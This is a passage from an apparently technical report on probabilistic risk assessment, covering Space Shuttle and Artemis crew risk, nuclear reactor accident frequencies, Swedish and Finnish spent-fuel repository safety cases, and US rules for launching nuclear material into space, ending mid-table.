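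That interval assumes every flight carried the same risk, which was far from true. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest PRA, which included the lessons of both accidents, to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. The result for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to Benjamin and colleagues. A news story on collectSPACE gives slightly different figures from a NASA study, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. At 1 in 10 per flight, the expected number of losses in the 25 flights up to and including Challenger's last would be two or three. The chance of losing at most one Shuttle would be about 27%, so the estimate is consistent with the single loss that occurred.

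Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger then cut the risk by about 40%. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon in the late 1990s to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank. More debris then struck the spacecraft during launch, and the risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. A successful flight therefore made the next one safer only if engineers learned about a fault from it and fixed it.

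### What the early estimates had missed

In the Challenger accident, hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a booster and burned into the external tank. In the Columbia accident, foam from the tank punctured the front edge of a wing. Both times, one part damaged another that it was never meant to affect. Benjamin and colleagues point out that PRA is good at tracing failures along the connections engineers designed, but usually poor at finding this kind of damage. Tests of separate parts tend to miss it too.

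The retrospective calculation was repeated as if neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident had happened, with today's much lower probabilities for booster failure and debris strikes. This reduced the estimated risk before Challenger's last flight by a factor of about five, to roughly 1 in 50. The result only approximates what a careful analyst would have concluded in 1986, and it leaves out any danger that the Shuttle's 135 flights never revealed.

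The O-ring leak was a known accident scenario, but officials had misjudged its probability. Engineers had found eroded seals after earlier flights. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the O-rings were not supposed to erode, and that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, "there was no safety factor at all". NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some points lay at twice the predicted value.

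Feynman also tried to allow for undiscovered faults. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so this came to a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. NASA's managers had put the total probability of engine failure at 1 in 100,000. His method resembles the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but it needs a record of past surprises, which a new system does not have.

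### Core damage in the worldwide record

Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts at commercial power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by then, so the rate was one per 5,000 reactor-years. This is four times the central estimate in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, though within its stated range. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, whereas a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would produce only about one.

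The answer depends on what analysts count. The table gives a 95% interval for each rate, calculated on the assumption that accidents are independent random events. The American row is based on an assumed 4,000 reactor-years.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
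| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 550 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 720 |

The interval for damaged reactors is too narrow because one tsunami caused all three core melts at Fukushima, so they were not independent. The rate for the first two accidents is probably too high, since anyone who stops counting soon after an accident will overestimate the frequency. The American interval is so wide that it is compatible with almost any published PRA.

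Counting less severe accidents gives more data but estimates a different risk. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) found no authoritative public record of nuclear accidents and assembled one from the literature. For a sample of five random years, it reports a 14% worldwide frequency of an accident at level 7, the top of the international scale. It gives a 67% probability of at least one accident at level 4 or above.

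### Fukushima and two kinds of mistake

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out most of its electric power. Without adequate cooling, three reactor cores melted.

A risk analysis can fail to warn of an accident because it omits the scenario or gives it too low a probability. Suppose that a flood high enough to swamp a plant happens once in 1,000 years on average, and that half of such floods would damage the core. The true frequency of core damage from floods is then 1 in 2,000 per year. If the analyst leaves floods out, they contribute nothing to the total, even if a reviewer multiplies every probability in the model by 100. If the analyst includes them but assumes one flood in 100,000 years, the contribution is 1 in 200,000 per year. That is 100 times too low, but a reviewer can see the assumption, ask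 for the evidence and test a higher value.

Tsunamis were a well-known hazard in Japan, and Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk. They add that one such accident cannot prove that anyone had underestimated the risk, because it might have been an extremely rare event. That explanation is possible but not very likely. If 100 coastal plants had each run for 40 years, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a flood like the one at Fukushima, the chance of at least one flood would be about 4%. With an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 per plant, it would be 98%.

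Some of what happened after the flood is closer to an omitted scenario. John Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, writes that Unit 1 lost its means of removing heat because people did not fully understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions. He wants PRAs to cover accidents at several reactors at once, and to allow for blocked roads, failed communications and the steps by which operators might recover. An analyst could list "tsunami" as an initiating event, give it the right probability and still omit all of these.

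### Whether PRA is systematically optimistic

*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) uses Bayesian methods to compare the industry's PRA results with the accident record. It concludes that the record rules out those results at a very high confidence level, even if safety standards varied between regions and over time. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, quotes Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, who wrote that statistical studies had "almost universally" found that PRA greatly underestimates the risk. It also cites the physicist M. V. Ramana's objection to very low estimates for new designs, such as the French company Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors.

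A simple calculation shows how much the critics can conclude from three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years.

| Assumed average frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.00006% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against an average of 1 in 100,000 or lower for the reactors that the world has operated. It is much weaker evidence against 1 in 10,000, which is within the range that NUREG-1150 calculated for American plants.

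Defenders of PRA reply that the worldwide record is the wrong test, because a PRA describes one plant and covers a stated set of causes. The Reactor Safety Study examined two American reactors, while Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues add that the Three Mile Island accident became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that analysts did not then model. Excluding those two accidents leaves one in 15,000 reactor-years, which Benjamin and colleagues consider comparable to the study's estimate.

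The reply is fair to the analysts but less reassuring for anyone who uses their results, because people living near a reactor are exposed to the risk from operators' mistakes whether or not the PRA includes it. A single accident also supports the estimate only weakly, because the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 590,000 to 1 in 2,700. Benjamin and colleagues themselves conclude that the total risk in 1975 was probably 4 to 10 times the study's figure.

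Garrick, who helped develop PRA, regards incompleteness as the main criticism of the method. He says that analysts know how to do more complete assessments, but plant owners often choose not to pay for them because regulations do not require them. If he is right, much of the optimism in risk estimates comes from the scope of the studies, and more complete studies could reduce it.

Neither side can test the estimates for new designs directly. Operators would need nearly five million reactor-years without core damage to show with 95% confidence that it is rarer than 1 in 1.6 million per reactor-year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, take a middle position. They consider PRA weakest at estimating the absolute level of risk and recommend combining it with statistics on precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage.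 If a fleet has 50 precursors in a decade, each with a 1% chance of leading to a core melt, the expected number of core melts is 0.5, even if none occurred. This method provides more data, but analysts still need a model to estimate the 1%.

### NUREG-1855 and decisions under uncertainty

The NRC's main guidance on these problems is NUREG-1855, by Drouin and colleagues. It recommends treating parameter, model and completeness uncertainty separately and finding out which uncertainties could change the decision.

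Suppose a plant owner wants permission to keep a backup pump out of service for longer, and the limit on the resulting increase in core-damage frequency is 10 per million reactor-years.

1. **Parameter uncertainty.** The analysts give each failure rate a distribution, use the same draw for identical components and calculate the mean increase. It is 4 per million, which is within the limit.
2. **Model uncertainty.** They look for assumptions that another competent analyst might replace. If cooling needs two pumps instead of one, the increase is 15 per million. This uncertainty is "key", because it could change the answer.
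3. **Completeness uncertainty.** The PRA leaves out fires. A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows that fires would add at most 2 per million. The total would then be 6, so the owner does not need a detailed fire model for this decision.

The owner now has to resolve the question about the pumps. It could run a test, accept a shorter outage or provide a temporary extra pump.

The NRC's lecture slides show how wrong an unchecked model can be. When researchers compared a simple model of how fast fire spreads along electric cables with experiments, the median measured speed was about 15 times the prediction. The slides point out that an error this large requires a better model. A wider distribution around the old prediction would not be enough.

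The slides list several known gaps in reactor PRAs, including sabotage, design errors, poor safety culture, harmful actions by operators and combinations of severe hazards. Chernobyl and Fukushima both involved some of these. The NRC relies on safety margins and defence in depth for gaps that analysts cannot bound and for hazards that nobody has recognised.

### Safety margins and layers of protection

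A safety margin is spare capacity. If engineers expect a pressure of 3 units and build a vessel that fails at 9, it will survive excess pressure from many causes, including some they did not think of. The O-ring case shows that a margin protects people only if the operator treats unexpected damage as a warning.

Benjamin and colleagues propose a similar margin for probabilities. They compared early and later failure rates for several rockets. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, the initial risk from all causes was about 10 times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas it was about 3 times, and for Delta, which engineers developed from an earlier rocket after replacing its unreliable parts, there was almost no difference. Failure probabilities typically halved after about 40 flights. From this they suggest how much to add to a PRA result for a new system:

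| Type of system | Addition for missing risks, as a multiple of the PRA result |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, with the risk no longer falling | 0 |
| New, but with familiar technology and little time pressure | About 1 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 |

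If a PRA gives 1 in 500 and the multiple is 4, the added risk is 4 in 500 and the total is 1 in 100. The multiples come from a handful of programmes, and choosing one requires judging how much pressure an organisation is under. But adding nothing for a new system is also a judgement, and the rocket data suggest it is usually a poor one. The method is of little use for a repository, which has no early failures to learn from.

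Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a reactor, the layers include metal tubes around the fuel, a thick steel vessel, emergency cooling, a containment building and plans to evacuate people nearby. The layers can protect against accidents that nobody predicted, because a containment building holds in radioactive material regardless of what damaged the core.

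One shared cause can defeat several layers of protection at once, just as it can disable a pump and its spare. At Fukushima, the flood disabled normal and backup equipment together. Regulators therefore need to ask what the layers have in common, which is also the question PRA analysts find hardest to answer.

### The NRC's new reactor rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations completely. One result is a 2026 final rule that makes it easier to license commercial reactors whose designs the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised and tested. The rule applies to the older licensing routes and to part 53, a newer "risk-informed" route for reactors of any technology. "Risk-informed" means that the NRC considers PRA results together with other evidence, such as safety margins. Under part 53, an applicant must show that safety features work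 through a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience, so a favourable calculation alone is not enough. In May 2026 the NRC also proposed a part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks.

According to the presidential order, the NRC should look only at risks that arise from the new commercial use, not those the other department has already addressed. This saves work, and evidence from a tested reactor is better than a calculation for an untested one. But a second, independent review is one of the few ways to find a scenario the first reviewers overlooked. A short test programme cannot replace that review, because even with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 99% chance of completing 100 reactor-years without an accident. Applicants must still explain any changes in the design, the site, the hazards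 or the safety assumptions.

### Crew risk on Artemis

NASA has become more cautious about quoting probabilities for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general gave the agency's limits on the chance of losing a crew as about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for a whole landing mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. Some news reports mistook these limits, which the missions are supposed to meet, for estimates. If the addition for risks missing from the PRA is four times the PRA result, that result would have to be 1 in 150 or lower for the total to meet the 1 in 30 limit.

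The inspector general also found gaps in the planned tests of the landers. NASA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, but astronauts can get back into SpaceX's lander only by an elevator that rises about 35 metres. SpaceX and NASA are looking for another way in.

Before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon, officials refused to give a figure for the risk. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, reports that John Honeycutt, who led the mission management team, placed it between the 1 in 2 failure rate of new rockets on their first flight and the 1 in 50 rate of rockets that fly regularly. These figures covered any mission failure, not only the death of the crew. Honeycutt said of NASA's formal estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean". In the models, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest danger, but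 the damage that destroyed Challenger and Columbia occurred during launch.

NASA reported that the Artemis II crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. A safe return would have been 97% likely if the risk of losing the crew had been 1 in 30, and 90% likely if it had been 1 in 10, as on the early Shuttle flights.

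## Scenario-based safety cases in Sweden and Finland, 2011 to 2026

Sweden and Finland plan to bury spent reactor fuel in nearly identical repositories, and both judge them by a safety case, the whole argument that a repository will be safe. It covers the site, the design, the evidence for how each barrier behaves, the dose calculations and the remaining uncertainties. The developer revises it before each licensing decision. *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012), a peer review by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), explains that the developer need not resolve every issue before the first licence but should identify the open ones.

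Both countries use a Swedish design called KBS-3. Workers seal the fuel in a canister with a cast-iron insert and a copper shell five centimetres thick. They lower it into a hole in granite, 400 to 500 metres underground, and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. The canister is meant to contain the waste. If it fails, the clay, the rock and the slow dissolution of the fuel are meant to delay the release.

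### Sweden's risk limit

Swedish rules limit risk instead of dose. A representative person in the most exposed group may face a yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm of no more than one in a million. The regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), converts dose to risk at 0.073 per sievert, so the limit corresponds to

0.000001 / 0.073 = 0.000014 Sv, or 14 microsieverts (μSv) a year

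This dose is about 1% of the natural background dose in Sweden and about a seventieth of the later limit for Yucca Mountain. DOE's highest mean dose for Yucca Mountain, 2 millirem (20 μSv) a year, would be above the Swedish level. If only a few people are exposed, for example by drinking from one well, SSM accepts a risk ten times as high.

Because the limit applies to risk, a 1% chance of receiving 1,400 μSv a year counts the same as a certain 14 μSv.

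The rules also become less strict for periods further in the future. SSM asks for a detailed risk analysis for the first 1,000 years and a quantitative one up to about 100,000 years. From then until a million years, it considers a strict comparison with the limit meaningless and treats the calculated risk as one indicator among several.

### Three groups of scenarios

In March 2011 the Swedish waste company SKB applied to build a repository for about 6,000 canisters at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. Its assessment, known as SR-Site, is SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011). DOE had combined its scenario classes into one mean dose for Yucca Mountain. SKB analysed three groups of scenarios separately:

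- **The main scenario** assumes that the last ice-age cycle, which took about 120,000 years, repeats until the end of the million years. A variant adds a long warm period caused by greenhouse gases.
- **Less probable scenarios** cover conditions outside the main scenario that could still plausibly occur, such as more severe erosion of the clay.
- **Residual scenarios** are "what if" cases. SKB assumes that a barrier has failed, whether or not anything could cause the failure, to find out how much protection the others give.

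SKB chose the scenarios by identifying what each barrier has to do and asking how it could stop doing it. A canister can fail if the copper corrodes through, the rock shears it or pressure crushes it. The clay can freeze, change into another material or erode until water flows through it. SKB then looked for every route to each of these failures and for combinations of them.

This is a useful check on a list of events because a cause missing from the list may still lead to a failure the analysts studied. But they must judge how severe that failure could be. TerraSalus, a consultancy, reviewed the report for the regulator, SSM, and found that SKB's method included all the expected steps (*Initial review of SR-Site main report*, 2012). That finding is about the procedure and does not rule out a missing route to failure.

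Within scenarios, SKB sampled uncertain inputs, calculated the mean dose at each date and included the estimated frequency of large earthquakes. Where it could not justify a probability for a whole scenario, SKB usually set that probability to one. When two scenarios were mutually exclusive, such as two future climates, it counted only the one with the higher dose. It also used the same sequence of climates in every calculation, which avoids one form of risk dilution.

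### How canisters fail

SKB ruled out crushing and found two ways in which a canister might fail within a million years.

In the first scenario, meltwater from an ice sheet reaches the bentonite clay around the canisters. The water contains so little salt that the clay can break up into tiny particles, which drift away through cracks in the rock. Once enough clay has gone, water flows past the canister and brings sulphide, which corrodes copper. SKB calculated that corrosion would remove at most a few millimetres of copper in a million years with the clay in place, but that an average of up to about one canister would fail without it.

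The second is an earthquake that makes a crack in the rock slip by more than five centimetres where it crosses a canister hole. SKB put the chance of at least one such failure at 8% over a million years and at about 1 in 40,000 over the first 1,000 years.

The result for corrosion depends mainly on how much water flows through the cracks. SKB could not determine from boreholes how all the cracks connect, so it used three models. In one, larger cracks always carry more water; in another, size and flow are unrelated; and the third lies between them. SKB did not weight the models. It also understood clay erosion poorly, so it calculated two bounding cases, one with no erosion and one with flowing water in the deposition holes from the start. The table gives the highest mean dose in μSv a year, for which the limit is 14.

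| Crack size and water flow | No erosion | Calculated erosion | Water flows past canisters from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly related | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Fully related | 0 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

If the clay erodes, the speed of erosion changes the dose by less than a factor of two, while the flow model changes it by a factor of about 3.5. More research on the cracks would therefore narrow the range of doses more than research on the speed of erosion. Whether the clay erodes at all matters most, because without erosion no canister corrodes through.

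The highest mean dose from earthquakes was 0.15 μSv a year. SKB added the worst corrosion case to the worst earthquake case, including one in which the clay erodes after the rock has sheared a canister. The sum stayed below the limit throughout. SKB described it as an upper bound and said the realistic risk could be anywhere between zero and that bound.

SKB also assumed, pessimistically, that people live wherever and whenever the contamination is worst and eat only contaminated food. It did not lower its risk estimate to account for the long periods when ice or sea would cover the site.

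In both failures, a single cause can defeat three barriers. Fast-flowing water removes the clay, corrodes the copper and then carries the waste quickly through the rock, and an earthquake can damage all three. In these cases SKB relied largely on the fuel itself, which dissolves very slowly.

### The "what if" cases

SKB's most severe residual scenarios show how much the dose depends on how quickly the fuel dissolves. In one, all 6,000 canisters have a large hole from the first day, but the clay and rock work normally. The dose is below natural background after about 10,000 years, and about three times the risk limit at the end of the million-year assessment period. If the fuel also dissolves within 100 years, the dose is still above background after 10,000 years.

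These cases address one of Ewing's complaints about performance assessment, that an optimistic assumption about the containers can hide the importance of other barriers. But they are less extreme than they look, because in all of them the groundwater still flows slowly and has favourable chemistry, and the tunnels are properly filled.

In a separate case, people abandon the repository before filling and sealing all the tunnels. Some canisters could then corrode through during the next glacial period, which SKB assumed would end about 66,000 years from now, and the dose would exceed the limit. Swedish guidance excludes future human actions from the risk total, so this result did not count against the application. The case resembles Nevada's objection about the drip shields because both concern work that a later generation must pay for.

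### The copper dispute

SKB's calculations assume that sulphide is the only substance in the groundwater that could corrode through a canister. Gunnar Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and other researchers in Stockholm challenged the underlying chemistry by reporting that copper gives off hydrogen in pure water without oxygen, a sign that the water itself is corroding the metal. Standard thermodynamics predicts almost no such reaction, and other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result.

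In SR-Site, SKB called the scientific basis for the reaction weak. It then assumed the reaction was real and calculated that it would add negligibly to total corrosion. This handles a disputed model well, because the conclusion does not depend on who is right about the chemistry. A later SKB report on the canisters, which OKDIARIO summarises, also found no reason to expect enough corrosion in pure water to affect safety.

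The dispute reached the government in January 2018. The Land and Environment Court in Nacka, which had examined the application under Sweden's environmental code, advised the government not to approve it unless SKB provided more evidence about the canisters. The court listed five uncertainties:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pits caused by sulphide
- cracks caused by sulphide in copper under stress
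- hydrogen making the metal brittle
- the effect of radiation on pits, cracks and brittleness

The last four are harder to bound than the first. To destroy a canister in a million years, uniform corrosion must remove an average of 0.05 micrometres of copper a year over the whole surface. A pit or a crack has to get through at only one point, so a limit on the total copper lost does little to bound it.

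SSM gave the opposite advice on the same day and recommended approval. SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and SSM replied that it still expected the repository to meet the safety requirements. The court and SSM disagreed partly about timing. The court wanted the doubts resolved before the government approved the project, while SSM was willing to examine some of them at later licensing steps. Waiting gives SKB time for longer experiments but makes design changes more expensive. The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022.

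### Finland's limits change from dose to release

For the first several thousand years, Finland caps the dose to the most exposed people at 0.1 mSv (100 μSv) a year. After that, it limits how much of each radionuclide may enter the environment. The table gives some of the yearly release limits that the Finnish regulator, STUK, issued in 2001, as SKB lists them. One gigabecquerel (GBq) is a billion radioactive decays per second.

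| Long-lived radionuclides | Limit (GBq a year) |
|---|---|
| Alpha-emitting radium, thorium, plutonium and americium | 0.03 |
| Selenium-79, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, uranium | 0.3 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 |

Analysts in Finland, like those at WIPP, divide each release by its limit and add the fractions, which must total less than one. The developer may average releases over up to 1,000 years, so a short burst adds much less to the total than its peak rate would. Finland's limits apply to the releases in the scenarios that the developer expects, whereas WIPP's limits come with probabilities.

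SKB used the Finnish limits as an extra test of its own repository. In its central corrosion case, the highest release of radium-226 was 29,000 becquerels a year, about a thousandth of the Finnish limit.

With a release limit, the regulator, not the developer, has to make assumptions about where people will live and what they will eat in 50,000 years. STUK based its limits partly on possible future ecosystems at the Finnish site and partly on the natural flow of radioactive elements in similar places. If STUK underestimated how much exposure a given release would cause, a repository could meet every release limit and still give people a higher dose than STUK intended.

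### The Onkalo licence

Finland's repository, Onkalo, is on the island of Olkiluoto. The waste company Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021, and the regulator, STUK, began its review in May 2022. The government extended the deadline several times, partly because Posiva kept changing the design. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* said that Posiva had to describe even the smallest changes in detail so that reviewers could assess their effect on long-term safety.

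During its review, STUK also reported "uncertainties in the safety case review" whose effects on long-term safety it still had to analyse, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. Onkalo depends on its bentonite clay as much as Forsmark does. In June 2026, Posiva chemist Lauri Parviainen told reporters that "if the bentonite stays in place, we are safe", according to TerraDaily.

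On 4 August 2026 STUK announced that the facility met the safety requirements and that it saw no obstacle to a licence. However, it proposed that Posiva do its first periodic safety assessment early, update the long-term safety case and add to some of its disposal plans, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

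The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, and must send STUK a safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case within ten years. Posiva cannot start until STUK has inspected the facility, and has not announced a start date.

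Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so no more than 600, or 18% of the total, would be underground when the update is due. If the new analysis reveals a problem, Posiva could still change how it handles most of the waste. By then it will have learned how well its workers can install the clay in wet tunnels, but much less about how the clay behaves under a melting ice sheet. The licence runs until the end of 2070, but disposal is expected to continue into the 2120s, so a later government will have to decide whether to allow the rest.

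### What separate scenarios leave out

Because SKB gave many scenarios a probability of one and others none, its results do not give a best estimate of the risk. This did not matter for the three models of water flow, whose mean dose would be 0.42 μSv a year with equal weights and 0.63 μSv with all the weight on the worst model. Both doses are far below 14 μSv a year, so there is no need to agree on the weights.

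A scenario's probability becomes important when its dose exceeds the limit, as in the case with holes in all 6,000 canisters. If the dose in that case were 1,000 μSv a year in the year 10,000, a 1.4% chance of the scenario would use up the entire limit. By the year 1,000,000, when SKB's calculated dose is three times the limit, it would take a chance of one in three. SKB left the case out of its total because it considered such a failure unrealistic, which is also a judgement about probability, though without a number. Someone who took the court's doubts about copper seriously might put the chance above 1.4%.

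A single mean dose would not necessarily settle this. DOE calculated one for Yucca Mountain and still treated installation of the drip shields as certain. SKB published the dose for the case it left out, so a reader who disagrees with SKB about the copper can assign that case a probability and work out the resulting risk.

SKB acknowledges that pessimistic scenarios are less helpful for deciding what to improve. Its sensitivity analysis picked out how fast the fuel dissolves, when canisters fail and how strongly the rock resists the movement of radionuclides, but it could not rank the probabilities that SKB had set to one.

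## Space nuclear launches since the 2019 rules

The 2019 presidential memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, usually called NSPM-20, replaced the launch procedure in the 1977 directive and added numerical safety guidelines, which that directive lacked. It covers plutonium generators, small heater units and reactors on both government and commercial flights.

### Dose guidelines and tiers

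The memorandum sets a target for the probability of an accident that exposes any member of the public to a given dose.

| Dose to a member of the public | Probability should not exceed |
|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

A dose of 25 rem is about 80 years of natural background radiation in the United States. The targets resemble the two probability limits for WIPP, but they are only guidelines. Planners and officials "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that a mission meets them, so a launch that misses a target can still go ahead. The guidelines also don't depend on how many people are exposed, so an accident that gives one person 20 rem counts the same as one that gives 10,000 people 20 rem each. However, the mission's safety report must estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem.

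A separate set of criteria sorts launches into three tiers, which determine who reviews and authorises them.

| Tier | Launches it covers | Who authorises a government launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the "A2 value" | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More material than that; or at least a 1 in a million chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor with low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an interagency review |
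| III | At least a 1 in a million chance of a dose above 25 rem; or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The White House, after an interagency review |

International transport rules set an A2 value for each radionuclide. For plutonium-238 it is 0.027 curies, so Tier I ends at about 2,700 curies. A Mars rover's generator contains 59,000 curies, so its launch falls in at least Tier II. In Tier III, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy can authorise a NASA launch or refer it to the President. Military and intelligence launches in that tier need the President's authorisation.

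A launch falls into Tier III at one-tenth of the probability that the guideline allows for the same dose. A launch with a 3 in a million chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem therefore meets the guideline but still needs White House approval.

### A board that evaluates but does not recalculate

NSPM-20 replaced the temporary panels of the 1977 process with a permanent Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Its members come from NASA, the EPA, the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, and, "as appropriate", the NRC. For government launches in Tiers II and III, the board judges the quality of the sponsoring agency's analysis and identifies significant gaps. It can recommend further work but, unlike the earlier panels, is "not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis".

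In *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook*, NASA's nuclear flight safety officer Donald Helton, with Garman and colleagues, describes how the board's reviews should work. A small group of board members reviews each mission, starting while the analysis is still under way. Their review builds on a technical peer review that the mission has to arrange. The group usually issues its evaluation 6 to 12 months before launch, then considers any later changes. As of 2023, the board had not yet taken a mission through the whole process.

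The NRC still does not license or approve launches. Shockley notes that its representative is an equal member of the board. However, the words "as appropriate" apply only to the NRC, so its place is less secure than the other agencies'.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, licenses commercial launches in all three tiers. The board reviews a commercial launch only if the Secretary of Transportation asks, though for Tiers II and III the Secretary must consult whichever agencies seem appropriate. The White House approval requirement applies only to government launches, so a private company with a Tier III spacecraft would need a licence but not the President's authorisation.

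### Working out the tier

The probability of a dose above 25 rem is the product of three factors:

P(accident) × P(release, given an accident) × P(dose above 25 rem, given a release)

Suppose these are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. Their product is 2 in 10 million, which is below the Tier III line. If the chance of a release is really 0.1, the result is 2 in a million and the launch belongs in Tier III, though it still meets the guideline of 10 in a million. If the last factor is also ten times too low, the result is 20 in a million, twice the guideline.

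Errors in the last two factors can easily occur together. If analysts underestimate how hot a propellant fire burns, for instance, they will probably underestimate both how often the containers fail and how much plutonium escapes. In practice, analysts have to repeat the calculation for each phase of the flight and add the results.

NSPM-20 does not specify whether to compare the mean, the median or a higher percentile with its thresholds. Helton and colleagues note that it provides guidelines but no method for making the comparison. NASA's handbook on nuclear flight safety (2023) also leaves the method open, and NASA expects later work to produce accepted standards.

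According to the handbook, NASA may have to determine the tier up to three times, first from similar missions, then from preliminary results and finally from the finished safety report. The handbook warns projects to allow time for a late change of tier and suggests that they might assume Tier III from the start.

### Mars 2020 and the Tier III line

The Perseverance rover left for Mars on 30 July 2020 with 4.8 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. The public analysis is by Clayton, Wilkes and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Assessment 2019 Update for the Mars 2020 Mission*, from Sandia National Laboratories. Clayton, in *Summary of the Nuclear Risk Assessment 2019 Update for the Mars 2020*, reports a 1 in 80 chance of an accident and a 1 in 960 chance of a release. About 8% of accidents would therefore release plutonium, and about one release in 1,000 would give someone more than 25 rem:

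0.0125 × 0.083 × 0.00096 = 0.0000010

The table compares the results with the guidelines, as chances per million launches.

| Dose to the most exposed person | Guideline | Mean | 90% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 25 millirem | 10,000 | 300 | 130 to 760 |
| Above 5 rem | 100 | 13 | 4.7 to 48 |
| Above 25 rem | 10 | 1.0 | 0.26 to 3.7 |

Even the upper ends of the intervals meet the guidelines. But the mean in the last row equals the Tier III threshold to the two digits published. The lower end of that row's interval would put the mission in Tier II and the upper end in Tier III, so the choice of statistic could determine whether NASA or the White House authorises such a launch.

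The published mean of 1.0 may also not average over all the uncertainty. If the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, the distribution's median is √(0.26 × 3.7), or 0.98, and its mean is about 1.4. The published figure is closer to the median, so it may average over chance events for only one central set of inputs, as NASA's best estimate for Cassini did. A mean of 1.4 would put the mission clearly in Tier III.

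Averaging over the weather could also lower the result. Clayton defines the maximum individual dose from an accident as an average over historical weather conditions. Suppose an accident would give someone 100 rem in 10% of weather conditions and 1 rem in the rest. The average is 10.9 rem, so an analyst who used it would not count the accident as exceeding 25 rem. Other assumptions overstate the risk. The analysts included workers and spectators, treated all the released plutonium as airborne and assumed that nobody would take protective action.

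The 2019 results differed greatly from an analysis of the same mission five years earlier.

| Result | 2014 | 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
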